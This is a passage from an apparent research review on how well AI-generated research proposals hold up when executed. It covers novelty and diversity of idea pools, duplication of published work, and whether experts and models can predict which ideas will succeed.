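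On the reviewers' overall scale, 3 meant a clear rejection from a major AI conference and 4 a milder one, so the average project would have been rejected whether the idea came from an AI or a human.

### What reviewers saw only afterwards

Reviewers of the unexecuted proposals often scored them on the assumption that the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea for reducing social bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", but warned that it might well fail. Almost every reviewer of the executed projects discussed the results. For example, one gave a low score to an AI idea called Empathetic Cascading Networks because it hardly improved on prompting a model to be empathetic.

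The finished papers also revealed problems that reviewers had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods, high compute requirements and results that might not generalise. Most of these problems concern the experiment more than the central idea. A lab could catch some of them when screening proposals by asking which existing method the new one has to beat and how much compute a single run would need.

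Poor execution probably doesn't explain the gap. Reviewers rated the AI and human projects almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.42 and 6.48 out of 10) and identically for code quality. The people who carried out AI ideas spent less time on them (93.7 hours, compared with 112.6 for human ideas), but they reported knowing their topics slightly better.

Changes to the experiments explain only a little more of the drop in scores for AI ideas. Participants made an average of 3.1 changes per AI idea and 2.9 per human idea. They replaced outdated models, added comparisons and, in one AI proposal, dropped a dataset that did not exist. The clearest difference was that in six AI projects, and no human ones, participants replaced the proposed human evaluation with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of the six, Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting, had excited reviewers largely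 because it included ratings from native speakers of several languages, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticised their absence. But when Si and colleagues removed all six projects from the analysis, the overall score for AI ideas still fell by an average of 2.01 points.

Fluent writing may also have raised the AI proposals' early scores. The proposals in the first study had the same style, but the AI ones were about 30% longer. In the second study, the people who ran the experiments also wrote the papers, so weak ideas no longer benefited from a model's prose. The study cannot separate the effect of fluent writing from that of reviewers' optimism about untested methods.

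### How far the results reach

The random assignment was imperfect because only 43 of the 66 people who started projects finished them. Only one of the other 23 left because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out without inventing the method. The rest gave personal reasons, but if people were quicker to find such reasons when an idea seemed hopeless, the remaining projects would be better than average.

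The rule against changing the method also means the study tested the ideas as written. In ordinary research, someone who finds a flaw partway through will try to fix it. Allowing such fixes would probably have raised both groups' scores, and it might have helped the AI ideas more if their flaws were common but easy to repair. A lab deciding whether to run a proposal wants to know how well it could turn out if a competent researcher were free to revise it, which this study did not measure.

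Results from prompting projects are also hard to apply when compute is scarce, because these projects run on existing models and their main cost is labour. Each project cost about $2,660 in pay, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. Neither study tested an idea for a new training method. AI proposals for training methods might do worse if they tend to call for more resources than a lab has, as the six plans for human evaluation did. Or they might do better, since an evaluator can quickly weed out the failures. The Stanford results should apply better to other free-standing projects than to specific changes.

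### What is known about newer models

The largest uncertainty is whether these results hold for newer models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already a year old when the execution study appeared, and labs now choose among proposals from far more capable systems. No one appears to have published a repeat of the study with 2026 models. Cost may be one reason, since the 43 participants' pay alone came to roughly $114,000. Coding agents could make a repeat much cheaper, and *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) already has models carry out other models' ideas.

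Researchers prefer the proposals of newer models. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 blind comparisons between AI proposals. GPT-5.1 and two Claude 4.5 models were among the top four systems, and the open model DeepSeek V3.2 ranked above the older GPT-4o. The software around a model also affected its rating. One research agent raised DeepSeek V3.2's rating by 177 points, enough to win about 73% of comparisons with the plain model, while the other four agents lowered it. The study included no human proposals, so it can't show whether newer systems now write better proposals than people do.

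In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals from six AI models and 96 human papers from 2026, without being told which were which. The AI proposals scored close to the papers on presentation (58 against 63 out of 100) but trailed by more on feasibility (64 against 75) and by the most on expected success (50 against 71). Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but about nine points lower on expected success.

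This resembles the Stanford pattern, in which AI ideas were stronger in presentation than in likelihood of success. But the comparison favoured the human side, because its ideas came from finished papers, whose authors had already tested them and thought them worth publishing. The blinding was also weak, since reviewers labelled the AI proposals as AI-written 86% of the time. Most of the six models were small and inexpensive, so the best current systems might do better.

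The balance between novelty and feasibility depends heavily on the agent's setup. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran the Stanford agent on the newer model GPT-5.4, and a panel of AI judges gave its ideas 7.2 out of 10 for originality and 4.4 for feasibility. Ideas from The AI Scientist, another system running on the same model, scored 4.7 for originality and 7.9 for feasibility. Yu and colleagues also carried out ideas with a shared coding agent, but on benchmark tasks and mainly to compare AI methods with one another.

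AI judges are a doubtful substitute for experts here, especially on novelty. The originality ratings from Yu and colleagues' AI judges had a rank correlation of only 0.36 to 0.38 with those of the experts in the first Stanford study. *HindSight* (2026) compared AI ideas with research that people later published. Ideas that an AI judge had rated more novel were less likely to resemble that research (a correlation of −0.29), and those it had rated more feasible were more likely to (0.25). A low match doesn't prove that an idea is bad, because a truly original idea might also have no later counterpart.

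AI judges may also favour AI writing. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared one-page AI and human plans for eight physics and astronomy projects whose goals people had set. Human reviewers gave the AI plans 3.51 out of 5 and the human plans 3.52. Two newer AI models scored the AI plans about 0.9 points above the human ones. One of the AI judges that Bao and colleagues tested gave AI hypotheses 6.67 out of 9 for novelty and the scientists' own hypotheses 4.36.

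In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) compared 912 finished economics papers written entirely by AI with 41 from two leading journals, and attributed about 71% of the gap in quality to the ideas and 29% to the execution. But models did all the scoring, and the human papers were among the best in the field, so the study adds little evidence about how AI ideas compare with ordinary human ones.

### How large a discount?

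A lab that relies on review scores from before execution will run too many AI proposals, at least if its model and reviewers resemble those at Stanford. It can partly correct for this by subtracting the average drop in scores after execution, which was about two points overall for AI ideas and 0.6 for human ones. This still overrates AI proposals with very high scores, because scores before execution barely predicted scores after it.

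The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for the 24 AI ideas and 0.16 for the 19 human ideas. These correlations estimate predictive validity, the r in the earlier best-of-N formula, and both are below the 0.29 at which a thousand AI ideas overtook ten human ones in that example. The estimates are very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about −0.48 to 0.32 for the AI ideas and −0.32 to 0.57 for the human ideas. Noise in the final reviews also lowers the measured correlation, so the proposals may predict true quality a little better than this.

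Reviewers in the first study did not agree much. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves and compared which ideas each half placed near the top and bottom, the halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Suppose reviewers give an AI proposal an overall score of 7, which is 1.62 points above the average for the executed AI ideas. If the correlation between scores before and after execution is 0.3, near the top of the plausible range, and scores vary equally at both stages, the proposal's predicted score after execution is 3.41 (the AI average at that stage) + 0.3 × 1.62, or about 3.9. That is slightly below 3.97, the average for human ideas after execution. Subtracting the average drop from 7 would give a less accurate prediction of 5.0.

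There is better evidence that reviewers' initial scores for AI ideas should be discounted than for how large the discount should be. The final difference between AI and human ideas was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with treating the two as equally good. They don't support running an AI idea first on the grounds that reviewers found it more novel or exciting.

A lab can measure the discount for its own model by executing a random sample of proposals from each source. It would need about 90 from each to reliably detect a difference as large, relative to the spread in quality, as half a point in the Stanford scores. Running 180 free-standing projects at a hundred hours each would take 18,000 hours of work. Testing 180 specific changes in 50-GPU-hour pilots would take 9,000 GPU-hours, or about $27,000 at the November price of an H100.

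## How many different ideas does a large pool of AI proposals contain?

A lab gains from choosing among many proposals only if the proposals differ. The best-of-N formula treats each proposal as a separate draw from a distribution of quality, but a duplicate only repeats an earlier draw. N should therefore be the effective number of ideas, counting near-duplicates as one. This can be far smaller than the number of proposals a model generates. In the earlier example, reducing N from 1,000 to 50 raised the screening accuracy the lab needed from 0.29 to 0.70.

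In the first Stanford study, an agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 remained after Si and colleagues removed near-duplicates. They converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and discarded it if its similarity to any earlier idea on the same topic exceeded 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. The model repeated itself even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked it to avoid them. Each new batch contained a smaller share of new ideas, until the number of distinct ideas almost stopped growing.

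*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) ran the same agent on other topics but generated only 500 ideas per topic, of which 138 were distinct. If the topics were comparable, generating another 3,500 ideas would have added only about 60 distinct ones. The best-of-N formula puts the top idea 2.62 standard deviations above the average with 138 distinct ideas, 2.75 with 200, and 3.62 if all 4,000 had been distinct.

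The figure of 200 depends on the 0.8 cut-off, which the researchers chose by reading pairs of ideas, and on how narrow the topics were, so it is not a general limit. A lab working on twenty topics would get more ideas, and a newer model might repeat itself less.

Even distinct ideas tend to succeed or fail together if they rest on the same assumption, which makes them worth less than the same number of independent ideas. If the qualities of any two ideas in a pool have a correlation of ρ, the best idea's expected lead over the pool's average is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the ideas were independent. With ρ at 0.3, a thousand ideas give the same expected lead as about 180 independent ones. Measuring ρ would require running the ideas, so researchers usually measure how similar the texts are, or how often the same type of idea recurs.

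### Proposals that repeat published work

An idea can be unique within its pool and still duplicate a published paper. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 NLP experts to look for such duplication in 50 AI-written documents. Thirty-six were new proposals from the Stanford agent, four were examples from the Stanford paper, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three papers. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed.

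The source authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases, or 24%. The share was 36% when cases in which the authors could not be reached were included. The confirmed cases included two of the four Stanford examples. One of these, Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification, described a published method in new terms, calling a weighted adjacency matrix a "resonance graph". Stanford's reviewers, who were not looking for copies, had given it an average overall score of 6, above the AI average of 4.85.

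Instructions to presume copying may have made the experts more likely to find it, and source authors later lowered four of the experts' scores by at least two points. More importantly, the experts had no human proposals to check for comparison. The study therefore shows that copying was common in these systems' output, but not that it was more common than in human proposals.

Automated checks were poor at catching unoriginal proposals. The Stanford agent's own literature check removed only about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o disguise the ideas in 480 published papers as new proposals. With a literature search, GPT-4o caught 68.5% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 51.3%. Both caught about 89% when given the source paper, so the main difficulty was finding it. Current models may well search better.

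Repeating published work matters more for some kinds of proposal than for others. A free-standing project that repeats a published one wastes most of its compute, but a specific change is worth adopting whoever thought of it, and an earlier publication may be evidence that it works.

### AI ideas and human papers from the same areas

A much larger comparison from 2026 covers 219,655 AI ideas in 12 scientific fields. In each run, an agent received the titles and abstracts of five papers from one research area and proposed one idea. The researchers used five agent frameworks, ranging from a single prompt to Co-Scientist, in which several agents generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. They ran these frameworks with four open models and, on a small sample, with GPT-5.4. A language model then reduced every AI idea and human paper to its research question and method, which made the two easier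 to compare.

The researchers found four patterns:

1. **AI ideas were more concentrated.** The average distance between the embeddings of two AI ideas was smaller than that between two human papers from the same area. This held in every field except mathematics.
2. **They stayed closer to their starting point.** AI ideas were nearer to the five papers the agent had read than later human papers that cited at least one of those five.
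3. **They anticipated less of the next year's research.** The researchers listed the top 10% of keywords in each field's papers the following year. In computer science, AI ideas covered a share of them about 7 percentage points smaller than later human papers did.
4. **They fell in less-cited regions.** The researchers scored each AI idea by the citations of the 20 human papers nearest to it, adjusted for area and year. The average was 0.387, against 0.492 for later human papers.

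The first pattern appeared with every framework and model, but it was modest. On a second measure, distance from the centre of the research area, AI ideas averaged 0.340 and human papers 0.362, a difference of about 6%. A pool in which 200 ideas each appear 20 times has almost the same average distance as the 200 alone, so a lab can't use this result to work out how many distinct ideas it has.

Some of the second pattern may come from the comparison itself, because a human paper can cite one of the five papers in passing while studying something else. The fourth pattern is the weakest. When the researchers tested their citation measure on human papers, its correlation with a paper's own citations was only 0.155. GPT-5.4 scored about the same as the human papers on this measure (0.472 against 0.464), although its ideas were the most tightly clustered of any model's.

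The agents mostly kept the research questions from their five starting papers and changed the methods. Only 10.5% of ideas had a new question, while 90.4% had a new method. In one example, all five frameworks used the same model and read the same five papers on learning from graphs. They proposed PolyWalker, GraphMamba, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN and AdaptiveWalk-GNN. Four involve random walks and four involve polynomial attention or diffusion, both of which the starting papers had covered, so a lab that ran all five would mostly be testing similar methods.

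### Bridging and synthesis

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared ideas by type rather than by the distance between texts. They began with 11,683 published papers from three machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified four to eight earlier studies that probably led to it. Nine models then each proposed an idea based on the titles and abstracts of those studies, so every human idea had a counterpart from each model based on the same reading.

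Another model labelled every idea on two axes with seven categories each. The first axis is the opportunity, or why the work is needed, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation or a set of disconnected literatures. The second is the method, such as formal derivation, building a tool or combining existing approaches. The table also shows the study's entropy figures converted to an effective number of categories, which is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy.

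| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity is to bridge separate work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method is to synthesise or unify | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Effective number of opportunity types (of 7) | 6.1 | 2.9–4.4 |
| Effective number of method types (of 7) | 6.0 | 4.1–5.5 |

Chen and colleagues looked more closely at two of the models, summarising each idea in one sentence and recording its main verb. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the models' ideas and 2.35% of the human ones. People were about ten times as likely as the models to "replace" something, such as a faulty component. When given the same reading, the two models also produced ideas that resembled each other more than either model's resembled the human idea.

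Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured bridging even though its ideas scored slightly better than the human papers for identifying a precise bottleneck and avoiding boilerplate. Someone who read its proposals one at a time might not notice the pattern.

The task probably explains part of the difference. Giving a model several papers and asking for gaps across them encourages it to connect them, whereas the human authors may have started from a failed experiment or a hunch. Chen and colleagues tried other wordings and found the same preference, but the models still worked from a small set of papers. The human ideas had also survived execution and peer review, which may filter out routine combinations. Two bridging ideas can also be different projects, so a narrow range of types does not necessarily mean a small effective number of ideas.

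### What restores variety?

Changing the papers a model reads has been tested most directly. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) generated 45,000 ideas on 15 machine learning topics. Models wrote several ideas from each set of eight papers. Ideas from the same set were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas written from the topic alone. Pools of ideas from different sets were 10.2% to 18.1% more diverse than ideas written from the topic alone for four of the five ways of selecting papers, and about equally diverse for the fifth. Average quality scores from an AI judge changed little.

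A lab should therefore change the reading list between batches instead of asking for more ideas from the same one. It should also change the order, because whichever paper was listed first had the most influence, even after the list was shuffled. The benefit of supplying papers may be temporary. In the 2026 versions of four models, ideas written without papers had become more varied, and supplying papers no longer increased diversity on average.

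In Chen and colleagues' tests, two models' ideas moved slightly further from the human distribution when the models worked from summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts. Letting the models reason at length before answering made the concentration worse, raising the share of bridging ideas from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The best evidence on mixing models comes from ideas for consumer products. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) collected ideas for products that students might buy for under $50. On a scale where higher means more varied, human ideas scored 0.773 and a pool from four companies' models scored 0.763, a difference that could be due to chance. The best single model scored 0.756, while o3-mini, which repeatedly proposed desk organisers, scored 0.495, so most of the gain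 from mixing came from avoiding a repetitive model.

Random personas and design constraints also increased variety. Starting a fresh session for every idea sharply reduced it, probably because the model no longer had its earlier ideas in context. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) likewise reports that ideas from independent sessions vary less than ideas from independent people.

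It is unclear whether mixing models works as well for research. The two models that Chen and colleagues compared converged when they read the same papers, and *IDEAFix* (2026) found that ideas from different companies' models stayed similar even when prompts made individual ideas more novel.

Several other remedies have had smaller tests:

- **More agents.** *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that adding agents, lengthening their discussion and giving them more varied personas each widened the range of research ideas.
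- **Different researchers' backgrounds.** In a pilot for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), a model wrote one research direction for each of 24 researchers, and 22 were distinct. Two repeats in 24 is a lot for such a small pool.
- **Training.** *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes a small model whose coverage of research paradigms reached 0.943 out of 1, compared with 0.738 for an untrained counterpart. Training that rewards only high scores may have the opposite effect.
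- **Search strategy.** Wang and colleagues cite *Heuresis*, a 2026 comparison of how research agents search. Changing the strategy altered quality, diversity and novelty, but no strategy improved on the existing trade-off between quality and novelty.

### What if the crowded region is the productive one?

Concentration would do little harm if models clustered around good ideas, as they may for consumer products. Terwiesch and colleagues found that an AI idea was seven times as likely as a human one to rank in the top 10% for purchase intent. The further a human idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less people wanted to buy the product, which means that much of the extra variety among human ideas came from unpromising ones.

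However, purchase intent measures immediate appeal, and research proposals that appeal to readers often disappoint when someone runs them. The citation results suggest that most models, though not GPT-5.4, propose ideas in less productive regions, but the measure is weak.

There is some evidence that variety helps when the ideas are specific changes. *FML-bench* (2025) compared agents on machine learning research tasks and found that, with the same underlying model, agents that explored more varied changes tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, and a better-designed agent might explore more widely and score higher for separate reasons. When *FML-bench* kept the agent fixed and changed the model, variety was not decisive. A 2025 study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues, cited by Yu and colleagues, provides stronger evidence. It found that agents with more varied ideas performed better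 on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks. The study also included a controlled experiment that changed how varied the ideas were, and more variety led to better performance.

None of the studies of proposal-writing remedies ran ideas from both the wider and the narrower pool to see which pool's best idea was better. For ideas that are specific changes, a lab could test this by drawing equal-sized samples from the two pools, giving each sample the same GPU-hours, and comparing the top results over enough topics to average out luck. In the meantime, it can remove near-duplicates before anyone screens the pool and stop generating when a new batch adds few new ideas.

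## Can experts or models pick good proposals by reading them?

After removing near-duplicates, a lab still has more proposals than it can run, so someone has to choose among them by reading. Researchers have tested this judgement in two ways. In some tests the judge predicts which proposal experts prefer, and in others it predicts what the experiment will show. A lab that wants better models needs a judge that can predict results. Matching expert preferences is useful mainly for free-standing projects, which often have no score to predict, and its value depends on how good the experts' judgement is.

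### How often experts agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, seeing it beside two others that answered the same question. When two researchers both had a preference between two proposals, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

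The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each person's revised preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so agreement could not come from one colleague persuading another. Agreement was 68% for judgements the researcher was strongly confident in, up from 59% before the discussions, but only 49% across all revised judgements. Discussion seems to have helped people recognise which of their opinions to trust, without making those opinions more alike overall. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

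Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they weighted importance, novelty and tractability differently. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal, which is the only one of these causes that more careful reading would fix.

Low agreement limits how accurate the judges can be. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, as in the best-of-N formula. If two judges agree on a share p of randomly chosen pairs, the correlation between their scores is:

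correlation = sin(π × (p − ½))

For p = 53% this gives 0.09. A typical judge's correlation with anything else, including the eventual result, cannot exceed the square root of that, about 0.31. This limit is rough, because the data are also compatible with 58% agreement, which would raise the limit to 0.50. The proposals had also passed several rounds of selection by a model, which may have left them unusually close in quality. A pool that had gone through less selection should be easier to rank.

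Averaging helps when judges make independent mistakes. With the same 53% agreement, the limit for the average of five judges is about 0.58. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all five share, such as a preference for elegant methods.

Reviewers of finished papers don't agree much more often. Bao and colleagues used reviews of 26,731 conference submissions to compare papers in pairs, and found that independent reviewers favoured the same paper 61% of the time.

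### Predicting what experts prefer

Baig and colleagues made a test with clearer answers by keeping only pairs in which a highly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal 77% of the time. The models picked it about 41% to 60% of the time, and only the best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did better than chance, by a narrow margin.

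The 77% measures how experts do on pairs that an expert had found easy, so it is a poor guide to how well they would rank a lab's whole queue. The 53% is more relevant for that. One researcher supplied about 40% of the answers, so the test partly measures whether a model shares that person's taste.

Some of the models' errors have practical remedies. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, and a lab that uses a model as a judge should do the same. The models also favoured proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but on only 18 pairs. More reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% to 60% but did not consistently help any other model tested.

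Training a model on experts' ratings seems to work better than prompting a general model. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on scientists' ratings of AI hypotheses, then tested it on pairs that a single scientist had rated. In biology, it picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability of being true and 62% for feasibility. These figures exceed the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, but the comparison is loose because the model predicted one person's ratings of short hypotheses, while the reviewers were different people assessing whole papers.

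Untrained models did worse. Their scores correlated with the scientists' scores at 0.35 at most, largely because they put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging them to use the extremes barely widened the spread. When Bao and colleagues asked them to compare two hypotheses directly, accuracy rose to between 53% and 61%, but rewording the question shifted the answers.

A model that predicts experts' preferences well may still predict results poorly. If its scores contain no information about outcomes beyond the experts' ratings, its correlation with outcomes is its correlation with the ratings multiplied by the ratings' correlation with outcomes. For example, if the model's scores correlate at 0.5 with the ratings, and the ratings correlate at 0.3 with outcomes, the scores would correlate at 0.15 with outcomes.

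Other studies judge ideas by what researchers later cite or publish, rather than by asking experts. Baig and colleagues cite work that measures taste by how many citations papers receive, or how quickly. Citations are easy to collect, but papers on fashionable topics tend to get more of them. Zhong and colleagues compared models' proposals with what researchers in the same areas published the following year. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching those ideas, but an idea that nobody published that year could still work.

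### Spotting a flawed design

A judge who can't predict results might still be able to reject experiments that could never answer their own question. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoundnessBench* with submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference whose reviewers score soundness separately from overall merit. They kept only papers whose reviewers were confident and agreed closely. They counted a paper as sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 and as weak if it was 2 or less, and dropped those in between. A model then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, leaving out the results. This produced 641 sound proposals and 458 weak ones.

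Twelve models judged each proposal, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict one that told them to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong. The last column of the table assumes equal numbers of sound and weak proposals.

| Prompt | Sound proposals approved | Weak proposals approved | Sound share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 55% |
| Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 65% |

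Ho and colleagues conclude that a stricter prompt trades one kind of error for another. Their results support this, since the average of the models' accuracy on sound proposals and on weak ones was 59% with the standard prompt and 58% with the strict one. However, the two errors rarely harm a lab equally. A lab with thousands of proposals and compute for twenty loses little by rejecting a sound one, as long as others like it remain, so the strict prompt may suit it better. The lab would first need to check that the model approves some proposals, because GPT-5.4 rejected every one under the strict prompt, although it was the most accurate model under the standard prompt, at about 70%.

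ICLR's reviewers had seen the results, so they may have labeled a study unsound partly because it failed. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound.

Going by the published percentages, the researchers gave the same verdict as the conference reviewers on about 80% of the proposals, so a plan without results contains much of what reviewers react to in the full paper. When accuracy on sound proposals and accuracy on weak ones are averaged, the researchers scored about 75% against the conference labels, compared with 69% for the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same proposals. The researchers made the opposite mistake from the models, rejecting about 42% of the proposals labeled sound.

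The models' memory of published papers and how reviewers received them explains little of their leniency. Ho and colleagues looked separately at papers from ICLR 2026, using models whose training data ended too early to include them. These models approved 77% of the weak proposals, close to the overall figure. Hiding the names of methods changed the results by about one percentage point.

GPT-5.4 caught blatant errors. When Ho and colleagues inserted a severe mismatch between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A model is therefore a reasonable first filter for plans that make no sense, but it often misses subtler flaws. Newer models may catch more of them. Even a sound design can test an idea that turns out to be wrong.

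### Predicting which idea will win

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can predict experimental results. Given descriptions of two methods from the same paper, such as two ways of making a model ignore its safety training, the model had to predict which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The correct answer was the method that had won on most of them. Wen and colleagues further trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and connected it to a system that searched for related papers. With both additions, the model was right on 77.0% of 1,585 newer pairs.

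To guard against leakage, every test pair included at least one idea that had appeared after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search system could find only papers from before that date. Human checkers corrected the descriptions over four rounds, after which only 2.5% of the sampled pairs had a wrong answer.

A model could also do well by relying on superficial clues. For example, a new method usually beats older ones in the paper that introduces it, so a model could simply pick the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy barely depended on which idea was newer. They also tested 289 other possible clues, such as how specialised an idea was. On average, accuracy was 81% when the clue pointed to the winner and 69% when it pointed to the loser. Such clues seem to explain some of the system's success but not most of it.

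In a much smaller human comparison, groups of five NLP researchers judged 45 pairs in their own areas, spending about nine minutes on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. Choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the results gave 60%, but in practice people have to choose the expert before they know the results.

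Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with theirs 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority, so the experts may have been close to guessing. They also spent nine minutes with a short summary, which is less time than a lab would spend before committing thousands of GPU-hours.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) has the largest set of pairs, 11,488, drawn from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods by benchmark score. After training on most of them, a model with only 8 billion parameters was right on 77.1% of the 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*.

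In both studies, models judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and conflicting answers counted as wrong, so random answers would score 25%, not 50%. This makes GPT-5's 61.1% more impressive than it looks. It also casts doubt on Wen and colleagues' claim that untrained models, which scored around 50%, were only guessing. The human experts judged each pair once, so their chance level was 50%.

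Mule and colleagues' main test has weaker protection against leakage. They removed names and results from the descriptions and made sure no idea appeared in both the training and test sets. But both sets drew on the same rankings and the same years, so the model could learn which kinds of method tended to do well on a particular benchmark. A lab testing a new kind of idea has no such history. On 705 pairs from other fields, with results reported in 2024 or later, the best trained version scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%, both well above 25% but far below 77%.

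Both datasets also consist of published methods. Ideas that fail completely seldom appear in results tables, but a lab's queue may contain many of them. This could make published pairs harder to judge, because the obvious failures are missing, or easier, because authors wrote the descriptions after learning what worked.

Wen and colleagues ran one small test on unpublished work, using projects from the Stanford execution study. The system correctly predicted whether a new idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). This is the closest test to a lab's real decision, but it would not be very surprising to score this well by guessing. A system that always gave the same answer could also score above 50% if most of the ideas beat their baselines or most did not.

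### Predicting the size of an improvement

An evaluator scores specific changes numerically, so researchers can ask how large the gain will be. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out changes to working solutions on eight tasks from MLE-bench. Five models then predicted each new score from the current code, its score, the idea and the edited code. The analysis covered 269 changes and left out 19 others because the run failed or a model gave no usable prediction.

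Claude Opus 5.5 did best. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the measured changes, and it correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time. The correlation was 0.64 for Fable 5.1, 0.62 for GPT-6 Astra, and 0.42 and 0.36 for two open models. The models showed no bias towards their own ideas. Accuracy varied widely by task, and the two image tasks were the hardest for Opus 5.5.

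The correlation of 0.70 probably overstates how well Opus 5.5 would rank a lab's real proposals. Bansal and colleagues asked that half of the changes make the score worse, so that outcomes would be spread evenly. A lab's proposals are all meant to help, so their results would likely span a narrower range, which makes them harder to rank. If the spread of true results were 30% narrower and the model's errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.57.

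Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But a lab choosing proposals has only the predictions and must estimate the real gains from them. The study's figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 1, the real gain averages about 0.8. The lab should therefore reduce the predictions, as it would any noisy estimate, even though the models underestimate the changes that turn out to be large.

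*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used experiments closer to the work of an AI lab. Its 2,653 results took almost 172,000 H100-hours and covered changes to a model's main training run (pretraining), to its later training, and to how efficiently the finished model answers requests. Without seeing any earlier results, Claude Opus 5 ranked untested changes with correlations between 0.42 and 0.74, depending on the setting.

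Reading the context can improve a prediction. In one case, a variant of the Muon optimizer had usually helped in other settings, so a simple statistical method that looked for similar past experiments predicted an improvement. But the training recipe already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus 5, which read the context, predicted the loss almost exactly.

Its accuracy rose when it could read records of earlier experiments in the same setting, with the average correlation across five settings increasing from 0.51 to 0.77. Proposals thus seem hard to judge largely because the reader doesn't know how the particular system behaves. A lab can find this knowledge in its own logs, but only after it has run those earlier experiments.

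The choice of model also matters. In one setting, 13 models without such records had correlations ranging from −0.36 to 0.62, so a lab should test how well a model judges proposals before using it to rank the queue.

Even a perfect predictor would make some errors, because the same experiment gives different scores when repeated. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict 1,173 scores, given the earlier results from the same project. Using the last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. Rerunning some experiments with new random seeds showed that the minimum possible error is at least 0.21. Models have closed about half the gap between these two errors.

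### From accuracy to predictive validity

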